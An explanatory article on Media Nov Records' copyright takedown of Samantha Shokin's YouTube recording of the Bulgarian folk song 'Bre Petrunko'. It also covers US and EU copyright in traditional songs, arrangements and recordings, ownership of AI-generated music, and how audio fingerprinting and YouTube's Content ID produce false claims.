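# The Media Nov Records copyright claim against Samantha Shokin's "Bre Petrunko"

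## What happened to Samantha Shokin's recording

In October 2026, YouTube removed Samantha Shokin's 50-second recording of "Bre Petrunko", a traditional Bulgarian song, after a copyright complaint from Media Nov Records. Shokin, a writer and musician, had made the recording herself, and it had been on YouTube for about four years. Media Nov presents itself as a distributor, a company that delivers artists' music to platforms and often manages their copyright claims. Shokin contested the removal twice without success. Media Nov withdrew its complaint only after a news outlet wrote to it, and the video was back about a day later.

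Nearly everything publicly known about the case comes from Gault's *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (2026), which the technology news site 404 Media published on 16 November. Three other outlets followed a day later, with TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026), Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026). TechSpot and Novaknown mostly retell Gault's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. Shokin is the main source for the years before the removal, though Gault links to public traces of her story: the SoundCloud upload, the YouTube video and the shop page of a product that contained her voice.

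### The recording and the sample pack

Shokin recorded her version of "Bre Petrunko" during the Covid pandemic. Novaknown dates the song to the nineteenth century, and its melody and words are in the public domain, so anyone may use them. A recording of a particular performance has its own copyright, even when the song is in the public domain. Shokin could therefore own her fifty seconds of "Bre Petrunko" without owning any part of the song.

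She first uploaded the recording to SoundCloud, where it drew little attention. By Gault's account, she put it on YouTube two years later, and the video gathered 125,000 views in four years. That would make the recording about six years old, but Gault also calls it five years old. Rounding could explain the discrepancy. For example, if Shokin made the recording in late 2020 and uploaded it to YouTube in late 2022, then by November 2026 the recording would be nearly six years old and the video nearly four. Gault's figures support only approximate dates, with the recording made in 2020 or 2021 and uploaded to YouTube in about 2022.

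Then the video began to get more comments. Gault, writing in November 2026, dates this to "last summer", which probably means 2026 but could mean 2025. One commenter pointed Shokin to an electronic track whose video has more than 4 million views, roughly thirty times as many as hers. About 30 seconds into the track, she heard herself singing. She told Gault she first thought someone had stolen her voice without crediting her.

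Shokin asked DJs where they had found the recording, and they said they had bought it from a company called Loopmasters as part of a sample pack called "Folk Legends". A sample pack is a set of short recordings that music producers buy to use in their own tracks. A buyer would have had little reason to suspect that the singer knew nothing about the pack. Gault reports that dozens of songs used her voice.

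Shokin contacted Loopmasters, which apologised, said it had not known, and granted her royalties on the pack. How her recording got into "Folk Legends" remains unexplained. Shokin told Gault that she didn't love how the arrangement came about but was satisfied with it. She was at least earning something and knew where her voice was going.

By then, though, the same few seconds of singing were in her own video, a commercial sample pack and a great many tracks by strangers. Any of those strangers might have a label or distributor that enforces copyright for them, and matching software can mistake one recording for another when both contain the same sample. That is one possible explanation of what followed. IBTimes UK describes the later trouble as a separate dispute, and nobody has established whether the two are connected.

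### The video disappears

In October 2026 Shokin found that her recording was gone from YouTube. Gault does not give the exact date of its removal. The complaint had come from Media Nov Records, a company she did not know. It was registered in Ireland in October 2025, years after she made the recording. The company told 404 Media that it runs 500 YouTube channels. Those that 404 Media examined carried AI-generated images and repetitive electronic music, so Gault calls the company a content mill, an operation that publishes cheap, repetitive material in bulk.

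Shokin expected YouTube to correct the mistake quickly once she explained it. The song was in the public domain, she had the original audio files, and she could point to her dealings with Loopmasters.

The coverage makes it easy to lose track of exactly what Media Nov did. Gault writes of a "copyright strike" against the song and calls Shokin's replies "counterclaims", while the IBTimes UK headline uses "copyright claim". These terms come from two separate procedures, with quite different results for the person who uploaded the video.

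A claimant can send YouTube a removal request, a legal notice asking it to take down a video for copyright infringement. If YouTube accepts the request, it removes the video and gives the channel a penalty called a copyright strike. The uploader can respond with a counter-notification, a formal legal notice asking YouTube to restore the video. Both notices are based on a US statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA).

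The other procedure uses Content ID, YouTube's system for comparing uploads with files from approved rights holders. A match generates a Content ID claim. The video usually stays up, and the rights holder can take the advertising money or just track the viewing figures. According to YouTube's help pages, Content ID claims differ from removal requests and copyright strikes, and usually don't affect the channel.

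Journalists are not solely to blame for the confusion. YouTube describes the same automatic match in nearly identical words in *Learn about Content ID claims* and *Learn about copyright claims*, using "Content ID claim" in one and "copyright claim" in the other. "Copyright claim" can therefore be YouTube's name for a Content ID claim, but in ordinary English it covers any assertion of copyright, including a removal request.

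The evidence suggests that Media Nov filed a removal request rather than a Content ID claim. The video's disappearance doesn't settle the question, since a rights holder can also set Content ID to block a matching video. The best evidence is YouTube's last refusal, quoted by Gault, in which YouTube told Shokin it was unclear whether she had "a valid reason for filing a counter notification". Uploaders file counter-notifications against removal requests and disputes against Content ID claims. The strike on Shokin's channel also suggests a removal request, and TechSpot reports that Media Nov eventually withdrew one. However, both Gault and TechSpot suggest that a reply like Shokin's could argue against demonetisation, the loss of a video's advertising income. That argument fits a Content ID dispute and makes little sense for a video that YouTube has already taken down.

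There is less evidence about how Media Nov picked out Shokin's video. On its website, the company advertises automated DMCA takedowns, management of Content ID, and AI that identifies its clients' music across platforms. Novaknown states as fact that the company's automated tool targeted her. That may well be true, but the advertising shows only that the company offers such a tool, not that the tool, rather than an employee, found this video and filed this request. The obvious way to find out would be to learn which work in its catalogue Media Nov believed Shokin had copied. 404 Media asked, and the company did not answer.

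### Two refusals and no reply

Shokin filed two counter-notifications, and YouTube rejected both. In the second rejection, it advised her to contact the copyright holder. Gault points out that the song has no copyright holder, so in practice this meant writing to the company whose complaint she was contesting.

Shokin emailed Media Nov and got no answer, and she could not find a working phone line. 404 Media later tried the Los Angeles number on the company's website and, according to Novaknown, found it busy every time. Loopmasters wrote to Media Nov on Shokin's behalf and also got no reply.

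Shokin told Gault that she wanted to talk to a human being, because any human would see that something was wrong. She was probably right about her own side of the case, which a person could have checked in a few minutes by listening to the original files. Gault reports that YouTube relies on automated systems to process copyright complaints and tends to approve them automatically, but the wording of the last refusal doesn't show whether an employee or a program considered her reply.

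Under US law, according to Novaknown, a claimant has ten business days after a counter-notification is accepted to show that it has gone to court, or the video is restored. YouTube refused both of Shokin's counter-notifications, so the ten days never began. Media Nov could therefore keep the video offline without suing or answering its email.

### What Media Nov said when 404 Media asked

TechSpot gives the fullest summary of what happened after 404 Media wrote to Media Nov. The company quickly replied that it would investigate the claim and correct any error. It then asked Shokin for the original audio files, evidence of the recording, publication dates and other documents to prove that the recording was hers. It blamed its spam folder for its earlier failure to reply to her and Loopmasters.

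It was strange for Media Nov to ask Shokin to show that she owned her performance only after obtaining the removal on its own assertion. She was in a good position to do so, since she still had the original files and had published the recording years before the company existed. The company's age doesn't defeat its claim outright, because a new distributor can represent old works, but Media Nov didn't name the old work, as one would expect it to in that case.

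The named composer, Philip Koutev, was a Bulgarian who popularised an arrangement of "Bre Petrunko" in 1963. An arrangement is a new version of an existing composition, and copyright can protect only the arranger's own additions. Media Nov told Shokin that the rights in Koutev's composition and arrangement were distinct from the rights in any sound recording, and that it "also holds certain rights relating to the relevant musical content".

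The distinction is correct, but it does little to support Media Nov's claim. Rights in an arrangement are separate from rights in a recording, so holding the first would not make the company the owner of Shokin's performance. It might still give the company grounds for complaint if she had sung Koutev's version, but Media Nov did not say that she had. Nor did it say, in the passage TechSpot quotes, that it represented Koutev's work. "Certain rights" could refer to the arrangement, to somebody else's recording of the song, or to a dance track that includes Shokin's own voice. According to the headlines, Media Nov claimed her recording as its property. Its claim in this email, to unspecified rights in unspecified content, is vaguer and hard to test.

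Minutes after asking for proof, Media Nov emailed both Shokin and 404 Media to withdraw the removal request. Novaknown instead reports that the company dropped the claim within minutes of 404 Media's first email. TechSpot's order of events is more detailed and more believable, since it leaves time for the promise to investigate and the demand for documents. It also makes the withdrawal look odder, because a few minutes is hardly enough time for Shokin to gather files and for the company to examine them. Her evidence is therefore unlikely to have changed Media Nov's mind. The most likely cause is a journalist's attention, since her own emails and those of Loopmasters had achieved nothing.

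The company's stated reason was that the video had "not generated revenue or received views", although it had about 125,000 views. The company may have meant the period since the removal, when nobody could watch the video. Either way, the reason is irrelevant to the complaint, because whether a video infringes copyright does not depend on how many people have seen it. Novaknown interprets the remark as a sign that such claims are made for money. That may be so, but one sentence from a company that had changed its position within minutes is weak evidence for it.

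Shokin got her video back, but Media Nov still claimed an interest in the music. It maintained that it was surrendering no rights and had just written that it intended to begin "appropriate legal proceedings" over what it called the underlying copyright dispute.

The recording reappeared on YouTube around 24 hours after the withdrawal, and YouTube confirmed that it had restored the video. All the coverage dates from 16 and 17 November, but the video was already back by the time most people heard of the case, so the coverage dates don't establish that the removal was also in November. As of early December 2026, there was no news of a lawsuit and no further public statement from Shokin, YouTube or Media Nov.

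## Who can own a traditional song and a recording of it

A recorded folk song can carry up to three copyrights, covering the composition, an arrangement of it, and the sound recording. Nobody owns the composition of "Bre Petrunko", Philip Koutev's heirs (or whoever acquired his rights) probably own an arrangement, and Shokin owns her recording. Media Nov has not shown that it owns any of these.

### The composition, the arrangement and the recording

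Section 102(a) of the US copyright statute, Title 17 of the United States Code, lists musical works and sound recordings as separate categories. A work in either category has copyright if it is original and its author has fixed it in a lasting form, such as a score or an audio file. The standard of originality is low. According to a House of Representatives report on the 1976 Copyright Act, printed beneath the section in govinfo's *Title 17*, a work need not be novel, ingenious or beautiful. The author doesn't have to register the work to own the copyright.

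EU law reaches a similar result through different rules. Courts protect a composition or arrangement if it is its author's own intellectual creation. Recordings are covered by separate "related rights". The performer holds one, and the producer who first records the sounds holds another, which requires no creativity.

A traditional song usually has no copyright because it is too old, and often nobody knows who wrote it. Bulgarian law explicitly excludes works of folklore from copyright, along with ideas, news and official documents, but it protects arrangements of folklore.

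Under section 103(b) of US copyright law, also in govinfo's *Title 17*, an arranger owns only the additions. According to the House report, a new version does not affect the public domain status of the older material, though people commonly misunderstand this. If an arranger adds three vocal parts to a folk tune, the arranger can own those parts, and everyone else can still sing the tune.

The additions also have to be substantial enough to count as original. In 2017 a federal judge in New York ruled against two publishers that claimed copyright in the best-known verse of the civil rights song "We Shall Overcome". Their version differed from an older, public domain one mainly in using "shall" instead of "will" and "deep" instead of "down". The judge found these changes too small to qualify for copyright.

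A sound recording can have more than one author. The House report in govinfo lists the performers and the record producer, who sets up the session and then captures and edits the sounds, as possible authors. Shokin sang "Bre Petrunko" and made the recording herself, so she has a good claim to both roles. Her copyright covers the sounds in her file but not the melody.

The copyrights also last for different lengths of time. The EU terms below come from a 2006 directive, which a 2011 directive amended to protect recordings for 70 years instead of 50.

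| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Author's life plus 70 years; generally 95 years from publication if published before 1978 | Author's life plus 70 years |
| Arrangement | The same terms, counted from the arranger's death or the arrangement's publication | Arranger's life plus 70 years |
| New sound recording, made by an individual and released soon after | Author's life plus 70 years | 70 years from release |

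Shokin's US copyright will therefore last for 70 years after her death. If she first released the recording on SoundCloud in 2020 or 2021, her EU rights should run until the end of 2090 or 2091.

### Why a similar recording does not infringe

Copyright in a composition and copyright in a recording differ in what counts as copying. Someone can infringe a composition without using the original recording. The House report on section 106, in the govinfo edition (2024), states that imitating or simulating a substantial part of a work can infringe it, as exact duplication can, but notes an exception for sound recordings.

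That exception is in section 114(b). According to the text in OpenJurist's *17 USC 114*, the rights in a recording do not extend to another recording that consists entirely of "an independent fixation of other sounds", even if the new sounds imitate the old ones. A singer can therefore record her own exact imitation of somebody's performance and release it without infringing the copyright in the original recording. She may need permission from the song's owner if the song itself is still under copyright, but a traditional song has no owner.

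A US appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, applied the rule in October 2025 in *Richardson v. Kharbouch*. In 2012, sixteen-year-old Eddie Lee Richardson made a hip-hop beat and uploaded it under the name Hotwire the Producer. Some months later he heard the rapper Karim Kharbouch's hit "Ain't Worried About Nothin" and came to believe that it used his beat. Richardson had registered his track as a sound recording. According to the court's opinion, published by FindLaw, this kind of copyright protects against duplication of the digital track but permits imitation of the underlying music. Richardson had no evidence that Kharbouch had duplicated the track, so he lost without a trial. The court required proof of actual sampling, and IP Update's *Ain’t worried about local rules* (2025) notes that this was the first time the Seventh Circuit had addressed what evidence such a claim requires.

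European law also ties the producer's right to the recorded sounds. *Pelham* was a dispute over a sample of about two seconds from a track by the German group Kraftwerk. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that even a very short sample can infringe the producer's right, unless the new track changes it so much that a listener can't recognise it. Playing the same rhythm again in a studio would not have used Kraftwerk's recording.

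Media Nov could have had a claim based on a recording only if Shokin's video contained sounds taken from a recording that the company owned or represented. A resemblance between two women singing "Bre Petrunko" would not be enough. Shokin also could not have copied a track made after she uploaded hers.

The dance tracks that sample her voice are a harder case because they contain the same sounds as her video, but the tracks took those sounds from her recording. A producer who built a track around her voice could own the beat, the bass line and whatever else was new, but under section 103(b) would have no exclusive right in the voice. If the producer used her voice unlawfully, section 103(a) would also deny protection to the part of the track that contained it. The House report, again in govinfo, gives the example of an unauthorised translation of a novel, which could not have copyright at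 all.

Buying the "Folk Legends" sample pack in good faith is not a defence to infringement in US law, although it can reduce the damages a producer owes. Shokin's later royalty agreement with Loopmasters may have settled the matter for producers who bought the pack. Even a fully licensed producer, however, would ordinarily be allowed to use her voice but not to stop her from using it herself.

### The song and Koutev's version of it

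The words of "Bre Petrunko" describe a village dance. *Bre Petrunko* (Houston, 2018), a page of the Society of Folk Dance Historians, gives a translation in which the singers have looked everywhere for a dance and found none. Petrunka's village has three, and she leads the first. A wild young man joins the head of the line beside her, tears her bouquet and muddies her slippers. Houston places the song in Shopluk, a region in western Bulgaria.

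The song's age is harder to establish. The nineteenth-century date comes from Novaknown, which cites only Gault's article for it, and Gault calls the piece a public domain folk song without naming a collector or a first publication. The exact decade would not matter legally for a song that old, but if "Bre Petrunko" were really a twentieth-century composition in folk style, its composer might own the melody.

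This is a reasonable worry with the Bulgarian choral repertoire. Penn Libraries catalogues an album by the Pennywhistlers, an American folk group, that includes both "Bre Petrunko" and "Vido Vido Byala Vido". The catalogue lists M. Kouteva, presumably Koutev's wife Maria, as author and composer of "Vido Vido Byala Vido". It lists no composer for "Bre Petrunko" and credits Koutev only as arranger. A Bulgarian choir that sang the piece in London in 2014 credited it as traditional, arranged by Filip Kutev (another spelling of Koutev), according to ChoirPlace's *Bre Petrunko/ Бре, Петрунко* (2014). These credits don't prove the song's origin, but they suggest that Koutev arranged a traditional melody.

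Koutev (1903–1982) and Maria founded Bulgaria's State Ensemble for Folk Songs and Dances in 1951, and he directed it until his death. Bulgarian National Radio's *Filip Kutev* (2025) says he took folk songs with a single vocal line and arranged them for a choir singing in several parts, while preserving the authentic melody. If he arranged "Bre Petrunko" this way, most of what he added was harmony. He may also have added an introduction, an ending, a rhythmic change or a countermelody, and copyright could protect any of these that was original.

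TechSpot dates the popularity of Koutev's arrangement to 1963, which isn't necessarily when he wrote or published it. The date may reflect the ensemble's success abroad. According to BNR's *Dragana and the Nightingale*, The New York Times published a famous review of the ensemble on 7 October 1963. Koutev had been producing arrangements for years by then, and BNR dates their fifth volume to 1959. Houston took the words of "Bre Petrunko" from a collection of Koutev's songs whose title marks fifteen years of the ensemble. If those years are counted from 1951, the collection dates from about 1966.

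### Is the arrangement still under copyright?

In the EU, copyright lasts for 70 years from the 1 January after the author's death. Koutev died in 1982, so his original additions are under copyright until 31 December 2052 in every EU country, including Ireland, where Media Nov is registered, and Bulgaria.

In the United States, a work published before 1978 generally gets 95 years of copyright from publication, so an arrangement published in 1963 would be protected until the end of 2058. However, many foreign works of that period had no US copyright for decades, because their owners had not completed American formalities or the United States had no copyright treaty with their country. Congress restored copyright in many of these works through section 104A of Title 17. Restoration took effect on 1 January 1996 for works from countries that already belonged to the Berne Convention, the main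 international copyright treaty. A work qualified only if it was still under copyright in its home country.

Bulgaria had joined the Berne Convention in 1921, and Koutev had been dead for only thirteen years in 1996, so his arrangement very probably qualified. Its publication date is uncertain, but US copyright would still apply in 2026 under either likely date. It would last until the end of 2046 if the arrangement came out in 1951, the year the ensemble began, or until the end of 2061 if it first appeared in a collection of 1966.

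One possible exception is an arrangement first published in the United States, or published there within 30 days of its first publication abroad, because Section 104A would not restore its copyright. If it was published in 1963, the owner would have had to renew the US copyright in its twenty-eighth year. But Koutev was writing for a Bulgarian state ensemble, so it seems much more likely that his arrangement was published in Bulgaria well before any American edition.

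### Media Nov's argument at its strongest

The most favourable interpretation of the "certain rights" in Media Nov's email is that the company was claiming rights in Koutev's arrangement. Koutev's additions to the song are probably under copyright, and Shokin could have infringed it by singing them, even without copying anyone's recording. US law offers a compulsory licence for audio releases of many songs, but not for videos. The arrangement's owner could therefore have had a lawful basis for requesting removal. Shokin's answer that "Bre Petrunko" is in the public domain would not have defeated this claim, because the song's public domain status does not extend to the arrangement.

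Media Nov would have had to identify the arrangement, ideally with a score, show which parts of it Koutev had added, and prove that it held rights in the work. Koutev's rights would normally have passed to his heirs, unless he had already transferred them or Bulgarian law gave some of them to the state ensemble. Under US law, a transfer of copyright ownership, including an exclusive licence, generally requires a signed document. "Certain rights" could mean many things, because an owner can divide each exclusive right indefinitely and different people can own the pieces, as the House report in govinfo explains. For example, a company might be allowed to distribute one choir's recording of the arrangement but have no power to enforce rights in the arrangement itself.

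The claim would probably have failed when Koutev's work was compared with Shokin's fifty seconds. If Koutev kept the traditional melody, a single voice singing it uses none of his harmony. The claim would be stronger if Shokin had layered several vocal parts that matched his, or if her melody followed a change he had made. Anyone with the score could check this in an afternoon, but when asked, Media Nov did not name a work to compare.

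Media Nov would not have owned Shokin's recording even if it could have proved all of this. The owner of an infringed arrangement can try to have the video taken down and sue for damages, but winning does not transfer the singer's performance to the owner. Section 103(b) keeps the two copyrights independent.

The statutory definition of a derivative work, quoted in the House report on govinfo, includes sound recordings, so section 103(a) could apply to a recording that uses a protected arrangement unlawfully. If it applied to Shokin's recording, she might have lost copyright in the part that used Koutev's additions, and with it some of her power to act against people who sampled her. Even then, nobody would have owned copyright in that part, so Media Nov would have gained no rights in it.

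"Certain rights" might instead refer to an old recording of the song, perhaps one by Koutev's ensemble. The University of Oregon's *Sound Recordings*, a chapter of an open textbook, explains that US federal copyright originally covered only recordings made on or after 15 February 1972, and that Congress extended protection to older ones in 2018. The owner of a 1963 choir recording could therefore act against people who copied or sampled it. The rule on independent recordings would still protect Shokin, since she sang the song herself.

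### What a company can own in AI-generated music

Nobody has established how much of the music on Media Nov's channels was AI-generated, or whether any of it was involved in the claim against Shokin. If a track in the company's catalogue was entirely AI-generated, the company might have no US copyright in it to enforce.

The leading case on AI authorship is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author, and the US Copyright Office refused. A federal court upheld the refusal in 2023, and an appeals court agreed in March 2025 that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which left the appeals court's ruling in place. The human-author requirement applies to every kind of work, including compositions and sound recordings.

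*Thaler* did not decide how much a person must contribute to count as the author of a work made with an AI tool. The appeals court did not need to, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine was the author and had raised his own contribution too late. *AI Music Copyright*, an article by the music vendor Silverman Sound, nonetheless treats the case as settling that writing a prompt does not make someone an author.

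The Copyright Office's January 2025 report on copyrightability is the better source for the rule on prompts. The Office concluded that prompts alone, with the tools then generally available, do not give a user enough control over the output to count as its author, even if the user writes a long prompt or tries many versions. In a passage that Silverman Sound quotes, the Office wrote that copyright is available only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". The report does not bind the courts, but it guides the officials who decide on registrations.

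Under this approach, a company can own parts of a track that it made with AI. If an employee writes a melody and lyrics and a generator turns them into a finished song, the company can own the melody and lyrics that remain recognisable in the result. It can also own sufficiently creative edits, or a creative selection and ordering of tracks on an album. Copyright in the selection would not extend to the generated tracks, so anyone could copy one on its own. A company that typed a short description and uploaded the result could claim very little.

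People in the industry tend to put this more simply. In spring 2026, a user of the distributor Vydia made copyright claims against YouTube videos by a folk musician named Campbell. Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, denied that AI had any part in those claims, and Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) quotes his explanation: "You cannot copyright AI". That is a fair summary for a wholly AI-generated track, but too broad for one that contains a person's own melody or singing.

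The best-known lawsuits over AI music are about training rather than ownership. Record companies sued the music generators Suno and Udio in 2024. Brooklyn Law School's *Music Copyright in the Gen AI Age* explains that the companies accused the services of training on enormous quantities of copyrighted music. A ruling on whether that training was lawful would not decide who owns the songs the services generate.

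European law is less settled. Its test of an author's own intellectual creation suggests that the author must be human, as in the United States, but a producer's right in a recording requires no such creation. A company could therefore argue that it gets this right simply by arranging for a generator to produce and save the sounds. That argument would be weaker in the United States, where the House report on govinfo excludes from protection sounds fixed "by some purely mechanical means without originality of any kind".

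Media Nov might have an additional argument in Ireland, where copyright law protects computer-generated works, meaning works with no individual human author. The law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for such a work as its author, and protects the work for 70 years from the date it is first lawfully made available to the public. It is unclear how far this rule is compatible with the EU's test of intellectual creation. The rule would also be of limited use in a DMCA removal request, because the company would still have to meet the US requirement of a human author.

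## How software matches recordings, and how a shared sample can mislead it

Content ID recognises music by audio fingerprinting, which reduces a recording to a numerical summary and searches other audio for the same summary. Media Nov's advertised AI tool probably does something similar, although the company has not explained its method. A match is good evidence that two files share sounds, but not of who owns them. This matters in Shokin's case because dozens of tracks by other people contain her voice.

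### How a fingerprint works

The best-documented method is that of Shazam, an app that names a song from a few seconds of sound a phone records. *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (Wang, 2003) explains how it worked when Shazam's database had about 1.8 million tracks. Content ID is a different system, but according to TechSpot's *How Shazam Works*, the core principles of audio identification have not changed since then.

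The software first turns a recording into a spectrogram, a graph of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It then keeps only the time and frequency of each peak, a point with more energy than those around it. Peaks usually survive background noise, phone compression and changes to the bass or treble. Wang compares the resulting scatter of dots to a star field.

A single dot is not distinctive. If the software divides the frequency range into 1,024 steps, a dot can have only 1,024 values, and many songs will contain the same one. The software therefore pairs each dot with several that come shortly after it and turns each pair into a hash, a single number that encodes the two frequencies and the time between them. For example, one hash might stand for 440 hertz followed half a second later by 660 hertz. If the time gap also has 1,024 possible values, there are about a billion different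 hashes, so a hash is about a million times more specific than a dot. Pairing each dot with ten others means ten times as many entries to store and look up, but Wang estimates that the search is still about 10,000 times faster overall.

The hash leaves out the pair's position in the song, which the database stores separately. A snippet from the middle of a track therefore produces the same hashes as that part of the full track.

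To identify an unknown recording, the software computes its hashes and looks each one up. Unrelated songs will share a few hashes by chance, so the software also checks whether the matches line up in time. For example, hashes at 2, 5 and 9 seconds into the unknown recording might also occur at 62, 65 and 69 seconds into a stored song. The difference is 60 seconds every time, as it would be if the recording started 60 seconds into that song. Chance matches would give scattered differences. The software counts how many hashes share the most common difference and declares a match if the count passes a threshold. The system's operator chooses the threshold. A lower threshold catches more real copies but also produces more false matches.

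This method can work with very little of the original sound. Wang found that the software could match a badly degraded 15-second clip when only 1% or 2% of the hashes survived. It recognised half of the ten-second clips in a test against 10,000 songs, even when noise recorded in a pub was about four times as powerful as the music. It could also identify several tracks playing at once. Finding a singer's voice under a drum beat is a similar problem, so ten seconds of sampled singing could well be enough. Shazam occasionally received reports of wrong identifications, but Wang often found that the software had been right, because one track had sampled the other.

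Other systems use different features of the sound. *Application of Audio Fingerprinting Techniques for Real-Time Scalable Speech Retrieval* (2024) summarises one approach that treats the spectrogram as an image and analyses it with wavelets, which pick up both coarse and fine detail. In 2007 the Google engineers Eugene Weinstein and Pedro Moreno had software learn a set of elementary sounds from music and represent each song as a sequence of them. Many newer systems train a neural network to turn each short stretch of audio into a list of numbers, with similar lists for clean and noisy copies. The system then looks for the most similar lists instead of identical hashes, and their order in time still helps separate real matches from chance ones.

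### Audio ID and Melody ID

Rights holders supply Content ID with recordings called reference files. YouTube makes a fingerprint from each file and compares it with uploads, as its *What is a reference?* explains.

*Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of the comparison, based on a Google patent. The first, Audio ID, looks for the same recording. If it finds no match, Melody ID looks for the same tune. The software follows this order separately for each entry in YouTube's database, so one video can receive both audio and melody claims from several companies.

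Melody ID is meant to catch new performances of a song. The abstract in the European Patent Office's *Media Rights Management Using Melody Identification* (2013) describes its purpose as identifying compositions even when an upload doesn't precisely match any known recording. A related patent, in RPX's *Syndication including melody recognition and opt out*, explains how the software builds a fingerprint by picking out the dominant notes of a recording and measuring the intervals between them. A tune that rises two semitones, rises two more and then falls four gives the sequence +2, +2, −4 in any key and for any voice or instrument.

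The two stages correspond to the separate copyrights in a sound recording and a composition. Ideally, Audio ID would match Shokin's "Bre Petrunko" only with files that contain her voice, while Melody ID could match it with anybody's version. Melody matching is a problem for traditional songs. If a company registered Koutev's arrangement as a composition, the melody fingerprint would include the traditional tune as well as anything he added. Melody ID could then produce a claim against Shokin for singing the traditional tune, which nobody owns.

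YouTube relies on claimants to say what they own and in which countries. According to Arnórsson and colleagues, it doesn't require them to say when a copyright expires. Content ID can therefore identify a song correctly and still produce a false claim.

### How often Content ID gets it wrong

Between 2023 and 2025, Arnórsson, Bechtold, Christian Peukert and Catherine Tucker tested the system by uploading 15,740 videos, each with a blank screen and a piece of music whose legal status they had researched. They kept the videos private and recorded which ones received Content ID claims, and from whom. Their paper, dated July 2026, is a preliminary draft, so the figures may change. YouTube may also have altered the system since the uploads.

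| Sample | What the researchers uploaded | Date of uploads | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary | 4,000 thirty-second excerpts of copyrighted recordings | December 2023 | A claim on every video |
| Public domain classical | 790 openly licensed recordings of public domain compositions | October–November 2023 | No claims |
| US–EU classical | Recordings of 630 compositions by 22 composers, all under copyright in the EU but only some in the US | February–April 2025 | US claims only where US copyright still applies |

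The researchers drew the contemporary excerpts from a list of more than 900,000 Spotify tracks in 6,201 genres, and chose them to cover the whole range of popularity. Content ID claimed 2,186 of the 4,000 excerpts, or about 55%, and 97.9% of those claims named the right song. The researchers could see only the labels on the reference files, so they counted a claim as right when the titles and usually the artists agreed. They used a language model to judge the 197 claims that simple text matching could not settle.

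Content ID claimed about 90% of the tracks from the three major record groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, but only 51% of the others. Among tracks of average popularity, after adjusting for the country of registration, the figures were still about 90% and 58%, so popularity does not explain the gap. The gap was widest for obscure tracks, because Content ID covers the major groups' less popular music almost as well as their hits. Some independent labels have no access to Content ID, and others may have decided that it isn't worth the cost, but the researchers could not tell how much each reason contributed. Shokin was a singer who had released her own recording, so she belonged to the group that Content ID covers least well.

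The public domain classical sample tested for the opposite error, claims that should not have been made. Nearly half of it came from the concert recordings of the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston, and the rest from piano collections by Kimiko Ishizaka and Bernd Krueger. The composers' copyrights had expired. The recordings may still have been under copyright, but their owners had released them under Creative Commons licences that let anyone reuse them, and YouTube does not allow Content ID claims on such material. Content ID still claimed 359 of the 790 videos, or 45%.

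Some of those videos received several claims, for a total of 417. Of these claims, 92.6% named the right composition, but all named the wrong recording. For example, Content ID might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as another artist's recording from 2010.

Arnórsson and colleagues conclude that the matching technology is generally accurate and that most problems come from the information rights holders supply. That seems fair for the 122 Melody ID claims, because the tune is the same whoever plays it, but it is too generous to the software for the 295 Audio ID claims. An independent performance doesn't infringe the copyright in a recording, so identifying the right Bach suite but the wrong cellist is a serious error. Some reference files may have contained the museum's recording under another artist's name, in which case the software matched the audio correctly and the error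 was in the label. The researchers could not listen to the files to check.

Wang reported that Shazam could pick the correct version of a song from several performances that were almost indistinguishable by ear. Content ID did much worse with classical music, perhaps because YouTube has set it to tolerate larger differences. Software might therefore mistake Shokin's "Bre Petrunko" for another singer's version even if the two recordings share no sample.

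### Who made the false claims

LatinAutorPerf appeared in 81 of the 417 claims on the public domain classical sample, or about 19%. Universal's publishing arm was next with 40, followed by the distributor Kontor New Media with 39. The major groups' record labels made few claims. Universal's made 21, Sony's 6 and Warner's 2. The researchers attribute the labels' claims mainly to confusion between recordings.

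Claims by LatinAutorPerf and its apparent affiliates often listed the wrong composer. One attributed a work by Joseph Haydn, who died in 1809, to Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. Listing a composer who died later can make an expired copyright look current. Arnórsson and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with "copyfraud", which means falsely claiming copyright in works that nobody controls. They also cite complaints from other YouTube users. But LatinAutor is an association of Latin American collecting societies, which license music for composers and publishers, and a large catalogue with badly matched names could produce the same errors without any intent to deceive.

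Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert were more definite in the abstract of an earlier version of *Out of Tune?*, where they said that copyright trolls drove the 45% rate of false claims. The 2026 figures don't support quite so strong a statement, because about four-fifths of the claims did not name LatinAutorPerf. Bad data and mistaken recordings account for at least some of those.

### Adjusting for music the software cannot recognise

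Content ID may fail to claim a video because the software can't recognise the music, or because nobody has supplied a usable reference file. The researchers wanted to remove the first cause from their figures, so they calculated an adjusted rate:

**Adjusted rate = (share of claims that name the right work × share of videos claimed) ÷ detectability**

Detectability is the probability that the software recognises a recording when it has a usable reference file. The researchers could not measure this directly, so they took a range of 0.90 (for degraded ten-second clips) to 0.997 (for full tracks) from Weinstein and Moreno's 2007 experiments.

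In the contemporary sample, 53.5% of recordings received a correct claim (0.979 × 0.5465). If the software can recognise 99.7% of recordings, the adjusted rate is 53.7%. If it can recognise only 90%, the rate is 59.5%, which still leaves about 40% of recognisable recordings without a correct claim. Technical failure therefore explains little of the shortfall. Missing reference files, restricted access and owners who chose not to claim probably explain most of it.

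The same calculation for the public domain classical sample gives an adjusted rate of 42.2% to 46.8% for claims that should not exist. This range is harder to interpret because the formula counts a claim as correct if it names the right composition, even though every claim named the wrong recording.

### Claims in the wrong country

In the US–EU sample, the researchers had to stop Content ID from matching the recording before they could test whether it would claim the composition. They removed high frequencies, altered the pitch and uploaded the result, repeating this up to six times. After this process, 1,368 of the 4,707 recordings still received only Audio ID claims. The software can evidently recognise some recordings even after considerable alteration. This matters for sampling because producers often alter the voices they use.

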